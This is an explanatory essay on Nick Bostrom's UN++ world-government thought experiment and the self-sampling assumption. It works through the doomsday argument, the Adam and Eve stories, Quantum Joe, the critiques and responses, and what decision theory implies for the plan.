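# UN++: Bostrom's world-government thought experiment and the self-sampling assumption

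## What is the UN++ scenario, and which assumption does it test?

UN++ is a thought experiment about probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised around the turn of the century. In it, a future world government learns that several gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and extremely violent flashes of radiation from space, will probably go off near human settlements. It cannot stop them, so it resolves to create huge numbers of additional people for every burst that happens. This resolution alone makes it confident that no burst will happen.

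The government's reasoning rests on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in a set called your reference class. UN++ tests this rule because if SSA justifies the government's confidence, there may be something wrong with SSA.

The rule belongs to anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may conclude from evidence they could have only because they exist and are in a position to gather it. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, illustrates the general problem with a fishing net. Someone who catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, in a net that lets smaller fish through has learned nothing about whether the pond holds small ones. Similarly, we would find that intelligent life had evolved on our planet however rare such life is, as long as it evolved somewhere, because only planets with intelligent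 life have anyone on them to look. Few people object to such simple corrections, but SSA goes a good deal further.

### The scenario

Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, imagines that by the year 2100 technology has made possible an all-powerful and extremely stable world government, UN++. Humans are certain to do whatever it decides they will do, but it does not fully control nature. There are signs that a series of n gamma-ray bursts is about to occur uncomfortably close by, which would damage human settlements without completely destroying them. Astronomical observations give each burst a 90% chance of happening.

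UN++ lists the possible bursts and passes a resolution ("the plan"). For each listed burst that happens, it will build enough additional space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever have lived by m. Two bursts would therefore multiply the total by m squared, and if none happens, the plan adds nobody. If m is large enough compared with n, UN++ can then be confident that the bursts will not happen.

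The plan consists only of a promise about what people will do after the bursts. It includes no shield or weapon, and nothing in it physically affects the sources of the bursts.

The story depends on the stipulation that humanity survives the burst. If a burst killed everyone, nobody would be left to build the colonies, and the total population would end up small. SSA favours small totals, so it would make a lethal burst more probable, whereas UN++ wants the burst to become less probable. The story also requires that UN++ is certain to keep its promise, that there are no extraterrestrials, and that all the new colonists belong to the same reference class as the people doing the reasoning. Bostrom grants that these conditions are empirically implausible.

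### How the assumption turns a position into evidence

Your birth rank is your position in the birth order of all observers. For someone alive today it is roughly 60 billion, if humans are the only observers. Birth rank is indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are rather than about what the world contains. Bostrom illustrates the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher John Perry. Two amnesiacs are lost on different floors of the Stanford library, and have read so much that they know every fact about the world, including that two amnesiacs are lost there. One of them then finds a wall map with a "you are here" arrow pointing to the second floor. He learns which floor he is on, but nothing new about what the world contains.

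SSA connects your birth rank to the total number of observers. The universal reference class contains every intelligent observer who will ever have existed. If you use that class, then on the hypothesis that there will be T observers in all, your chance of having any particular birth rank from 1 to T is 1/T. So the more observers a hypothesis implies, the less probable it makes your own rank.

The best-known use of this formula is the doomsday argument. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the 2002 book, Bostrom traces it to the cosmologist Brandon Carter, who never published it. The philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a version independently in 1993. Bostrom's worked example compares two hypotheses and pretends that no others are possible:

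- There will have been 200 billion humans in total.
- There will have been 200 trillion humans in total.

The prior is the probability you give each hypothesis before you take your birth rank into account. Having considered asteroids, nuclear war and other risks, you are fairly optimistic, and you give the small total 5% and the large total 95%. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence, here that your birth rank is 60 billion, if a given hypothesis is true. Under SSA, the likelihood is 1 in 200 billion for the small total and 1 in 200 trillion for the large one, so the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the total is small.

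Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines the two into a posterior, the probability you should hold after seeing the evidence. The prior odds on the small total are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by a thousand makes them 1,000 to 19. Taking your birth rank into account, and nothing else, has therefore raised the probability that the species will end early from 5% to about 98%.

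The doomsday argument updates your prior but doesn't supply it. If your prior for the small total had been one in a million, the same factor of a thousand would have raised it only to about one in a thousand. The argument also doesn't predict a date, because it counts births, not years. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails, but he also thinks most of the popular refutations of it are wrong. UN++ relies on the same mechanism, in which SSA penalises hypotheses on which you are unusually early. The plan ties an enormous future population to each burst, so SSA applies an enormous penalty to the hypothesis that a burst will happen.

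### Why anyone accepts it

SSA has defenders despite its consequences, partly because it seems sensible in some cases. The simplest of these is Dungeon, which Bostrom discusses at length in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of the book. The world consists of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. All the prisoners know this, but none can see the outside of his own cell. If you are one of the prisoners, how confident should you be that your cell is blue?

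Most people answer 90%, as SSA requires. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety win, compared with about fifty if they bet by tossing coins. Bostrom points out that this isn't enough to justify the 90% answer, because other rules do at least as well. A rule that gave the right colour for each prisoner by name would make all hundred win, but no prisoner has the information to identify that rule. If every prisoner were certain that their cell was blue, ninety would also win, but they would stake any sum at any odds, and couldn't change their minds if they stepped outside and saw red paint. If all the prisoners must have the same degree of confidence, 90% is the only figure at which no outside bettor can guarantee that they lose money as a group. How they came to be in their cells makes no difference, provided it gives them no clue about the colour.

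Dungeon alone does not justify the doomsday argument, because the number of prisoners is fixed, they all exist at once, and they don't know which cell they are in, while we know our birth ranks fairly well. Bostrom addresses these differences with further cases. In one, taken from Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand people receive them in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, so it seems that a reference class can include people from different times.

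Another case, Incubator, concerns what you should think once you know where you are. In the version in Bostrom's 2001 paper, a machine creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops. On heads it creates ninety-nine more people, in cells 2 to 100. You wake up knowing all this, step outside, and see that you are in cell 1. You were certain to be there if the coin fell tails and had a 1% chance of being there if it fell heads, so your confidence in tails should rise from 50% to 100/101, about 99%. Accepting this answer means still treating yourself as a random sample when you know which sample you are, which is the step that matters for the doomsday argument. Critics resist that step, so agreement about Dungeon doesn't imply agreement about Incubator. Some of them adopt a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, on which your existence is already evidence for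 heads before you look at the cell number.

Cosmology provides separate support. The universe may well be so large that, for each possible observation, someone somewhere makes it. Given enough space, random processes such as thermal fluctuations would occasionally produce a brain in any given state, including one with the impression of having just read a measuring instrument. A theory that gets the strength of gravity wrong but describes a large enough universe implies that some observers will get exactly the readings we get. The correct theory implies that too. If the evidence is only that someone made this observation, both theories predict it with certainty, and no measurement could decide between them.

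Cosmologists do test such theories, so that description of the evidence must be missing something. SSA adds that *we* made the observation. The probability of that is the fraction of observers who would make it if the theory were true. Bostrom points out in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* that the freak observers who get misleading readings are exceedingly rare. If the wrong theory were true, we would have to be among them, so our readings count against it.

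This is the stronger of the two lines of support, because it meets a need that working scientists have. It shows that science needs SSA or something much like it, but leaves open whether the reference class must include every observer who ever lives. The UN++ argument uses that inclusive class, and Bostrom goes on to explore narrower classes as the main way to avoid its conclusion.

### From Lazy Adam to UN++

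Bostrom introduces UN++ after a story called Lazy Adam, the second of three about the first humans. He tells it in the 2001 paper and again in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, chapter 9 of the book. Adam and Eve are the only people so far, and they know for certain that if they have a child they will go on to have billions of descendants. They also have a foolproof way of having a child. Adam is tired of getting up every morning to hunt, so he and Eve form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam then waits for the deer instead of hunting.

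On ordinary grounds, the chance that a wounded deer will come that morning is, say, one in ten thousand. But if no deer comes, there will be billions of people, and Adam and Eve will have been the first two. Suppose the total would be two billion. Under SSA, their chance of being among the first two is then one in a billion, whereas it is certain if the deer comes and they remain the only people ever. Multiplying the initial odds of about one to ten thousand by this factor of a billion gives odds of about a hundred thousand to one that the deer will come. Adam can apparently do this again on other mornings if he is willing to intend more and more descendants, so he seems able to bring deer to him by willpower.

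UN++ has the same structure as Adam's case, with the absence of a burst in place of the deer and the space colonies in place of the descendants. But people might one day set up a world government with a population policy. That makes its odd conclusions harder to dismiss than Adam's, which can seem like the bad luck of being one of the first two humans, a position nobody now alive can occupy. Bostrom allows that creating UN++ and persuading it to adopt the plan would be daunting, but doing so would take no magic and would put us in roughly Adam's position.

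The scenario is slightly older than the paper that made it known. Bostrom presented an earlier version of the material at a London conference on the doomsday argument on 6 November 1998, though he does not say whether it included UN++. The scenario certainly existed by June 2000, because it appears in the eighth chapter of his doctoral dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom 2000). There it is titled "The World Government" and is the last of four thought experiments. Lazy Adam is titled "Hunting with willpower" and Dungeon "Prison". The journal Synthese published the paper in June 2001, and Routledge published the book version in 2002, in a series of outstanding dissertations. The wording differs slightly among the three versions, but all use the year 2100, the 90% chances and the multiplication by m.

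### Two complaints against the assumption

People who dislike where this ends up can be making either of two quite different complaints, and Bostrom gives them opposite treatment.

One objection to SSA is that it gives us paranormal powers. We could, with effort, set up UN++ and have it adopt the plan, and SSA gives us good reason to think that the bursts would then not occur. The objection concludes that we can already prevent gamma-ray bursts by passing resolutions about space colonies, which is absurd, so SSA should be rejected. Bostrom calls this reasoning fallacious and denies that SSA gives us any reason to believe we have this supposed influence, which he terms anomalous causation.

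The other complaint is that SSA gives the government an absurd expectation. Under SSA, officials who knew that the plan was in force and that all the background conditions held should expect every one of n separate 90% forecasts to fail. The complaint doesn't depend on any claim about powers or causes. Bostrom agrees that SSA implies this expectation. He finds the consequences that survive his analysis "sufficiently repugnant" to justify looking for a more general theory, but admits that he has no further argument against anyone willing to accept them.

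## Why would the government expect the gamma-ray bursts not to happen?

Suppose UN++ lists a single burst and sets m at 1,000. The astronomers' 90% forecast means odds of 9 to 1 that the burst will happen. If it does, a thousand times as many people will ever live, so under SSA the officials' early birth ranks are a thousand times less probable than if it doesn't. This lowers the odds of the burst to 9 to 1,000, and its probability from 90% to about 0.9%.

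Bostrom says that the same kind of argument covers a list of n bursts, but he doesn't work it out. Reconstructing it requires assuming that the bursts are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the probability of the others. He makes that assumption about Lazy Adam's deer. To expect a wounded deer on each of ten mornings, Adam would have to intend about 10⁴⁰ descendants.

### The calculation

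Let N be the number of humans who will ever have lived if no burst happens. If k bursts happen, the total becomes N × mᵏ, and the probability of having any particular early birth rank is 1/(N × mᵏ). Each burst therefore divides the probability of the officials' birth ranks by m. The officials don't need to know the value of N, because it cancels when they compare different numbers of bursts.

Because the bursts are independent and each carries the same penalty, the government can update on each one separately. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a given burst is

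(0.9/m) / (0.9/m + 0.1) = 9/(9 + m)

and the probability that none of the n bursts happens is

(m/(m + 9))ⁿ.

For a list of ten bursts, the formulas give these results:

| m | Chance of each burst | Chance that none happens | Growth in total population if all ten happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no plan) | 90% | 1 in 10 billion | none |
| 9 | 50% | 0.1% | 3.5 billion times |
| 100 | 8.3% | 42% | 10²⁰ times |
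| 1,000 | 0.9% | 91% | 10³⁰ times |
| 100,000 | 0.009% | 99.9% | 10⁵⁰ times |

When m is 1,000, most of the remaining 9% is the probability of exactly one burst. By the formulas, the government should expect about 9n/m bursts when m is large, which is why m has to be large compared with n. If the list is twice as long, m needs to be only twice as large to keep the expected number of bursts the same.

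The number of people promised grows much faster. If UN++ chose an m of 1,000 and all ten bursts happened, it would have to create 10³⁰ times as many people as would otherwise have lived, and on the astronomers' figures alone there is a 35% chance of this. Bostrom concedes that such a plan may not be feasible, since the number of people rises so quickly with the length of the list. But the government could get nearly the same result by capping the increase at a trillion times the original population. The chance of no bursts would still be just over 90%, because the increase only has to outweigh initial odds of ten billion to one.

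The government's task is harder because the bursts are independent. If they were linked so that either all or none happened, the chance of none would start at 10%, and a much smaller promise would be enough.

### Shouldn't the known chances settle the matter?

An obvious reply is that the officials already know how likely the bursts are. The astronomers got their 90% estimate by studying the sky, and a person's place in the birth order seems to have no bearing on it.

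SSA rules out this reply, as Bostrom shows with Serpent's Advice, the first of his Adam and Eve stories. A serpent tells the couple that they can have sex without worrying about pregnancy, because a child would lead to billions of descendants, as in Lazy Adam, and make the two of them improbably early among humans. Once they account for being so early, the chance of pregnancy falls from about a half to less than one in a billion. Bostrom lets Eve know everything about the human reproductive system and gives her a huge pool of statistics, perhaps collected from lobotomised humans outside her reference class. Under SSA she should still treat the risk as negligible, because her statistics determine only the prior, which her birth rank then outweighs.

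Current physics implies that a population policy has no significant influence on distant gamma-ray bursts. Anyone who would take a long run of failed bursts as a sign of such influence therefore has strong reason not to expect such a run. Bostrom answers that a large enough shift in probability would overcome any confidence in current physics short of complete certainty. For example, if astronomers gave a burst a 99.9999% chance, UN++ could set m at 100 million and bring the figure down to about 1%. The arithmetic is right, but a critic may well distrust any rule that lets a government make a forecast event improbable by promising to create enough people.

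The underlying intuition, as the physicist Ken Olum put it, is that the chance of an event, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth, should not depend on its consequences. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, quotes the UN++ story in full and defends SSA against this complaint. He accuses Olum of confusing objective physical chances with the probabilities we assign because we are ignorant. We don't understand everything that causes asteroid impacts, so the probability we give them partly reflects our ignorance. The same is presumably true of the 90% forecasts in UN++, and it is less surprising that unusual evidence should change a probability of this kind.

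### Quantum Joe

That defence can't be used in Quantum Joe, the last thought experiment in Bostrom's paper, because the chance is objective and Joe knows what it is. Joe is an amateur scientist who has discovered that he is the only observer in the cosmos so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a physical chance of one in ten, and connects it to a machine that will make ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. A zero destroys the machine, and there isn't enough material left for Joe to reproduce in any other way, so he would be the only observer who ever exists.

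Joe knows that quantum physics describes the device correctly and that the many-worlds interpretation, on which every digit would come up in some branch of reality, is false. The odds on a zero start at 1 to 9. Any other digit would lead to 10,001 observers, and under SSA Joe's chance of being the first of them would be 1 in 10,001, whereas he is certain to be the first if a zero comes up. This raises the odds to 10,001 to 9, so he should be 99.9% confident of a zero, even though he knows it has a 10% chance.

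This appears to break the Principal Principle, which philosophers associate mainly with David Lewis. Roughly, if you know that the objective chance of something is 10%, you should be 10% confident in it, unless you have "inadmissible" information. The usual example of such information is a reliable report of how the event turned out. Bostrom uses a later version of the principle, which its authors designed to repair an inconsistency in an early formalisation:

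P(B | HT) = Ch(B | T)

B is the outcome in question, here a zero. H is the complete history of the world so far, and T is the complete theory of its chances. P is the confidence a rational person should have, and Ch is the objective chance. Joe knows all the relevant parts of H and T, so the formula seems to require him to be 10% confident of a zero.

Bostrom replies that the principle does not apply to Joe, because Joe's birth rank is inadmissible information. On Lewis's view, objective chances are concise summaries of patterns of facts about the world, and those facts do not include who or where you are. Bostrom is therefore not surprised that someone with relevant indexical information might have to depart from a known chance. Such information makes no difference in most situations, but he thinks it does here. Joe can consistently believe that the chance of a zero is 10% and be almost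 certain that he will get one, without doubting quantum physics.

The reply shows that SSA and the Principal Principle are compatible, but it gives someone who doubts SSA no reason to agree with Joe. An outside observer who knew the same history, including that Joe was the first observer, would give the zero a 10% probability. Joe knows only one more thing, that he is that first observer. This is relevant to what the device will show only if he should reason as a random sample from all observers, which is the point in dispute. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) instead develops a version of the Principal Principle that defuses the doomsday argument. Bostrom also calls Joe's second-guessing of quantum physics deeply counterintuitive, though he thinks it coherent.

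### Does the future have to be fixed?

John Leslie, who defends the doomsday argument, has a different objection. According to Bostrom, Leslie thinks Eve should not regard the risk of pregnancy as negligible, because the world is indeterministic. He thinks reasoning from SSA works smoothly only if the world is deterministic, or if the relevant parts of the future are already "as good as determined". Presumably this is because, if nothing yet settles how many people there will be, there is no complete population for anyone to be a random member of. Leslie also thinks the doomsday argument is seriously weakened if the world is indeterministic.

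If Leslie is right, Joe need not expect a zero, since nothing determines the digit in advance. Bostrom denies that determinism is relevant, but he also has an answer that applies even if it is. We can judge SSA by what it would imply if we knew that the world was deterministic, and Eve's conclusion would be just as strange in that case.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which the deciding fact is fixed from the start. We have built a device that will either destroy humanity or ensure that it survives among the planets for millions of years. It destroys us if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and we haven't been able to measure that digit. We should start at 50%, but after considering our early birth ranks, we should be almost certain that the digit is even. Schwarz calls this "seemingly unreasonable", and Leslie's objection doesn't resolve it.

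One could tell the UN++ story the same way. Gamma rays travel at the speed of light, so a burst a hundred light years away that will reach human settlements next year has already gone off. The government would then be reasoning about whether something had already happened.

### How certain the government has to be

The prediction relies on UN++ keeping its promise, on there being no aliens, and on the observers sharing a reference class. Small doubts about any of these assumptions can change the prediction substantially.

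Suppose that, before considering their birth ranks, the officials assign a 1% chance to a later government abandoning the plan and building no colonies. With one burst on the list and an m of 1,000, the probability of the burst then falls from 90% to only 9%, rather than to 0.9%. However large m is, the probability stays above about 8%.

With ten bursts, the same doubt overturns the prediction that none will happen. The officials could be so early because someone will abandon the plan, which has a probability of one in a hundred, or because all or nearly all of ten separate 90% forecasts will fail, which is far less likely. They should conclude that someone will abandon the plan and that the bursts will probably happen as forecast. The chance of no bursts rises a hundredfold, but only from one in ten billion to one in a hundred million. To expect all ten bursts to fail, the officials must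 put the chance that the plan will lapse well below one in ten billion.

Aliens weaken the argument because they make the new colonies a smaller share of all observers. If aliens outnumber humans by a million to one, a thousandfold increase in humans raises the total number of observers by only about 0.1%, and the probability of a burst stays at roughly 90%. Bostrom thought it almost certain that aliens exist if the universe is infinite, which the astronomical evidence of the time suggested it was. The reference class also matters because people outside it don't count towards the total, so creating them would not make the officials' ranks any less probable.

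Bostrom admits that it may take "an irrationally exaggerated faith in our capacity to know these things" to satisfy such conditions. Adam, too, could wonder whether he was dreaming or whether the message was authentic, even if God told him that any child would lead to billions of descendants. Bostrom credits Ćirković with the suggestion that "coherence gaps" like these might make the stories somewhat less troubling. He replies "Maybe so" but suspects that realistic numbers would only make the shifts smaller, which would make the weirdness harder to see without removing it. One could also make the shifts fairly large by adding detail to the stories, for instance that the people involved had spent years checking every condition and had several independent lines of evidence for each.

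The 1% example supports Bostrom when the list is short, since a fall from 90% to 9% is easy to notice, but it supports Ćirković when the list is long, since a hundredfold rise to one in a hundred million would make no practical difference. UN++ is so striking because its list of failed forecasts is long.

### Why the plan itself becomes improbable

Under SSA, we should also think it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever be in the officials' position. Bostrom argues that if UN++ ever carries out the plan, either a series of strange coincidences occurs or we turn out to be among the very first of an astronomically large number of humans. Because both are very improbable, he concludes that UN++ carrying out the plan is "about as unlikely as the coincidences would be".

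Under the earlier formulas, the probability of a given early birth rank is 1/N if nobody adopts the plan. If UN++ adopts it, each burst on the list has a 10% chance of leaving that probability unchanged and a 90% chance of dividing it by m. On average, each burst multiplies the probability by 0.1 + 0.9/m, which is close to a tenth when m is large. With n bursts on the list, being early is therefore about 10ⁿ times less likely if UN++ adopts the plan than if it doesn't. With ten bursts and an m of 1,000, the factor is about nine billion. Someone who had given the plan a one-in-a-million chance of adoption should lower that to about one in nine quadrillion.

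Ćirković suggests in a footnote that SSA, if true, might itself imply some sort of "doomsday" that would prevent a body like UN++ from being created.

All this gives us good reason not to worry about facing the problem ourselves, but it would do little to reassure delegates on the day of the vote. Suppose every condition holds and their count of likely votes makes them 99% sure the resolution will pass. Under SSA, they should lower that probability to about one in ninety million and expect something to stop the resolution. If it passes anyway, they should expect no gamma-ray bursts.

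## Does that expectation give the government power over the bursts, or a reason to adopt the plan?

Laid out in steps, the complaint that SSA gives us paranormal powers is a quick reductio, an argument that SSA must be false because it leads to an absurdity:

1. We could create UN++ and have it adopt the plan.
2. If SSA is correct, we have good reason to think that the bursts would then fail to happen.
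3. A long enough run of failures, matching the government's list, would amount to anomalous causation.
4. If we are able to bring about anomalous causation, we already have paranormal powers.
5. That is absurd, so SSA is false.

Bostrom accepts the third step only for the sake of argument. How many failed forecasts would amount to causation depends on what causation is, and the number might be so large that no government could promise to create enough people. He also says that SSA gives us no reason to expect a run of failures unless we think UN++ will exist and adopt the plan. His main objection is that being able to adopt the plan isn't the same as being able to stop the bursts. He leads up to it with a long analysis of Lazy Adam, who intends to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past his cave.

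### What would have happened to Adam

Bostrom agrees that, under SSA, Adam is rational to expect the deer. He denies that it would have come.

An intelligent onlooker outside Adam's reference class could know everything about the world that Adam knows. Because the onlooker isn't one of the first two humans, he has no surprisingly early birth rank to account for. He would therefore give the deer its ordinary chance of one in ten thousand, even after Adam forms his intention. Both reason correctly from the information they have, but at least one will turn out to be mistaken. Either could be wrong, since deer appear on cue in some possible worlds and not in others.

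Bostrom supposes that Adam and Eve existed and that Adam never tried his scheme, then asks what would have happened if he had. To answer this counterfactual question, he uses a simplified version of David Lewis's theory and looks at the closest possible world in which Adam forms the intention. This is the world most like the actual one in its laws and in its history up to that moment. Later events don't count towards closeness.

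In the actual world, no wounded deer was about to pass the cave, and as far as we know, the laws of nature don't allow anyone to control deer just by forming an intention. Both facts can also hold in a world where Adam forms the intention and no deer comes. If deer came whenever Adam intended them to, some would have had to start the morning in different places. If the pattern were reliable enough to count as causation, the laws would have to be different too. So in the closest world where Adam forms the intention, no deer comes and his scheme fails.

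Adam can follow this reasoning, but it depends on a fact he doesn't know, which is that many people, ourselves included, were born after him. If he knew that we would exist, he would have to give the deer no chance of appearing once he had formed the intention, because he has descendants only if the deer stays away. He can work out that any later people would disagree with him, but he has no reason to defer to people who may never exist.

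Adam should expect a deer if he forms the intention, but if he doesn't, he should think that no deer would have come even if he had. His choice can seem to affect the deer because it is all that differs between the two cases. Bostrom replies that the intention is a sign of a deer, for Adam, but doesn't cause one to come, just as a falling barometer is a good sign of rain but doesn't cause it.

A barometer is a reliable sign because changes in air pressure affect both its reading and the weather, and anyone who kept records could confirm the pattern. Adam's story has no such common cause, and the onlooker expects no pattern, which weakens the comparison.

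Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, describes what a real connection would require. An experimenter puts people in the first ten of a thousand rooms, and the tenth person tosses a coin and calls it. If he calls it wrong, she fills the other 990 rooms too. Suppose she knows in advance whether he will be right, has decided that you must take part, and gives you a random room from those she will use. If you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms, the odds are a hundred to one that he will call it correctly. Those odds depend on her using her foreknowledge to place you, and she can't treat every participant this way. If she instead draws everyone at random from a large pool, you learn nothing about the coin from your room number. Olum thinks our position in history is like the random draw.

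Bostrom also has to explain why anyone should trust SSA if it would have misled Adam. He answers that any rule for reasoning with probabilities will mislead some people in unusual circumstances, and few circumstances are more unusual than being one of the first two humans. In Dungeon, the ten prisoners in red cells lose their bets on blue, but their losses don't count against SSA, because the other ninety win. He admits that Adam and Eve's case is harder to assess, since they know far more than the prisoners and are comparing two hypotheses about how many people there will be.

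A later paper in Synthese, *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, contains a good reply to this. Suppose a theory implied that anyone who feels lucky should be 90% confident that a coin will land heads. The theory would be wrong even about people whose coins did land heads, because feeling lucky is no reason to expect heads. Similarly, Adam shouldn't be confident that a deer will come, whether or not one does. Bostrom's appeal to bad luck doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that Adam was reasoning well.

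### From Adam to the government

We can be sure that Adam's scheme would have failed, because we are looking back on it. But we might still create UN++, so Bostrom needs an argument that works without hindsight, for people who could carry out the plan.

Bostrom accepts that we have strong reasons to think that we are able to adopt the plan and that, if we do, we will have made the bursts fail. This assumes SSA and that a long run of failures would count as causation. Even so, it does not follow that we have strong reasons to think we are able to make the bursts fail.

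Bostrom says this doesn't follow, because both claims are consistent with a third: if we don't adopt the plan, it is false that the bursts wouldn't have happened if we had. Adopting the plan would give us evidence that we live in a world where the bursts don't happen. If we never adopt it, we lack that evidence, and we should judge what the plan would have done as we judged Adam's scheme. The closest world in which we adopt the plan has the same stars and laws as ours, so the bursts happen there too.

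A high conditional probability doesn't establish a counterfactual. If A is our adopting the plan and C is the bursts failing to occur, then P(C|A), the probability of C given A, is high under SSA. It doesn't follow that C would have happened if we had done A. Similarly, rain is likely given that the barometer falls, but on a dry day it would not have rained if someone had pushed the needle down. In UN++, P(C|A) is high only because the calculation includes our birth ranks. Bostrom thinks causation should be objective, so anyone who defines it through counterfactuals has good reason to leave out facts about who or when we are.

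Olum finds this "rather strange argumentation". In his version of the story, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and he notes that the plan would seem to work equally well if the star had already exploded but the effects hadn't reached us. He thinks it easier to reject the whole style of reasoning that appears to give us such powers. But Bostrom's claims, though they sound odd, are consistent. One is about what to expect if we adopt the plan, and the other is about what would have happened had we adopted it, if in fact we don't. The quick reductio therefore fails. Olum's suspicion is better directed at a claim Bostrom keeps, that adopting the plan would give anyone a reason to expect the bursts not to happen.

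Ćirković questions whether the supposed power would be absurd. He argues that backward causation is a problem only if someone could "bilk" it, by using the earlier event to prevent the later event that supposedly caused it. The standard example is a time traveller who kills his own ancestor. Ćirković sees no way to construct such a loop from SSA, because drawing conclusions about future observers doesn't remove anything they need in order to exist. This defends SSA against the charge of contradiction, but doesn't make it more believable that a resolution about colonies could prevent a burst.

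### What if the plan is already in force?

Bostrom's rebuttal applies to us because we haven't adopted the plan and have excellent grounds for thinking that we won't. It doesn't apply to officials who have adopted it. For them, acting is no longer hypothetical, so P(C|A) is the probability they should assign to the bursts not happening. If ten bursts are on the list, the officials should be confident that none will happen, even though the onlooker would expect about nine.

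Bostrom concedes this for officials who are certain that every condition holds. If such a run of failures would count as anomalous causation, he accepts that these officials would also have reason to believe in anomalous causation. Believing they had this power would still not give it to them. But a critic who finds the belief itself absurd can give up the quick reductio and keep nearly all of the objection.

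Bostrom's remaining reply is that, under SSA, we should think it astronomically unlikely that anyone will ever be in this position. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* contains several answers to this kind of reply. One is that we can judge how people should reason in a situation even if they could never rationally believe they were in it. For example, anyone who is certain of something should accept an even bet on it, even if nobody ought to be that certain. Another is that SSA's strange predictions also arise in less strange settings. Suppose a nuclear device will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and that humanity otherwise faces few threats and will probably become very numerous. Under SSA, the people alive before the draw should then expect a 47.

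Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, gives a version in which causal influence is impossible. Adam and Eve know pi to two decimal places and know how to calculate it to five. Before doing so, they decide to have a child unless the fifth decimal place is 7. They have no reason to favour any digit, so 7 starts with a probability of 10%. If having a child would bring the total number of people to two billion, SSA multiplies the odds on a 7 by a billion, and the couple should be more than 99.999999% sure that the digit is 7, although it is actually 9.

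The couple clearly has no power over pi. A physical constant might have had a different value, but pi has the same digits in every possible world, so it is false that the digit would have been a 7 if they had formed the intention. Bostrom's rebuttal works perfectly here, but it doesn't seem to make the couple's confidence any more reasonable. In ten versions of the story, one for each digit they might have named, the couple is almost certain every time but wrong in nine of them.

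A defender of SSA could object that the initial 10% is illegitimate because probability theory, strictly applied, gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. But people who haven't calculated the digit still need some degree of confidence about it, and 10% is the natural choice. Unless a defender can explain why SSA shouldn't apply to that kind of ignorance, the example shows that SSA's strange predictions don't depend on any confusion about causes.

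### Should the government adopt the plan?

Suppose the officials accept SSA and have not yet voted. Whether they should adopt the plan depends on how they should treat the evidence their own choice provides, and decision theorists disagree about this.

Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the option you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. With ten bursts on the list and an m of 1,000, the officials should expect nine bursts if they reject the plan and about 0.09 if they adopt it. Bostrom says that under non-causal theories of this kind, they should therefore adopt the plan if a burst would be bad enough.

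If the officials adopt the plan, they should be 91% confident that they will never have to build a colony. But the remaining 9% includes tiny chances of enormous obligations, such as having to increase the human population 10³⁰-fold if all ten bursts happen. Averaged over every outcome, the plan would multiply the population by about nine billion. Officials who thought that each additional person made things worse overall by a fixed amount would need to dread the bursts a great deal before they voted for it.

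Under causal decision theory, you should choose the option that would cause the best results and ignore what your choice merely indicates. If a run of failed bursts wouldn't involve anomalous causation, the plan would prevent no bursts. The government would have to build colonies for every burst that happened, so it should vote against the plan.

The answer is less clear if such a run would count as causation. The officials should then adopt the plan only if they have the power to stop the bursts, and they can't find out whether they do before they vote. Their best evidence is their own guess about how they will vote. If they expect to adopt the plan, they have reason to think they have the power, so they should adopt it. They should reject it if they expect to reject it, since that suggests they lack the power. Bostrom calls this a "somewhat degenerate" problem, in which the government should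 do whatever it first guesses it will do.

He doesn't say what that first guess should be, but SSA seems to provide one, since under SSA the plan is extremely unlikely to be adopted. If the officials start from that guess, they should vote no according to causal decision theory.

*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes the opposite predicament. You may take box B alone or add a second box containing $1,000, and a highly reliable predictor puts $1 million in B only if you take B alone. You learn that if you take both boxes, the predictor will decide what to put in B after seeing your choice, but if you take only B, he has already decided, based on his prediction. A causal decision theorist who expects to take both boxes then has a reason to take only B, and one who expects to take only B has a reason to take both, so either expectation undermines itself, whereas the government's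 expectation would confirm itself.

Bostrom doesn't think the government's choice can count for or against SSA. People who accept SSA will call whatever choice it implies rational, and its critics will disagree. Either side would be assuming what it needs to prove, so he expects other arguments to settle the dispute.

### Save the puppy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the problem in 2021 with a case called "Save the puppy". You wake up in a world with no other people. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you can't reach, and next to you is a button that will create a trillion more people. You firmly commit to pressing the button unless the boulder swerves. If the chance of a swerve was one in a million, SSA now makes the odds about a million to one that the boulder will miss the puppy, because otherwise you would be the first of a trillion people.

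Carlsmith objects to the expectation itself. He thinks that committing to press the button won't save the puppy, and that you shouldn't expect it to. Bostrom's distinction between indicating and causing doesn't answer this objection, because Carlsmith isn't claiming that SSA gives you a causal power.

He believes in acausal control, in which your choice settles something it doesn't causally influence, so his objection isn't that choices matter only through what they cause, either. His main example is a pair of identical, deterministic computer programs that receive the same inputs. Whatever one chooses, the other chooses too, however far apart they are, so each settles what the other does by choosing. He would also happily press the button if a nearly infallible predictor had put a force field around the puppy if and only if she foresaw that he would press it.

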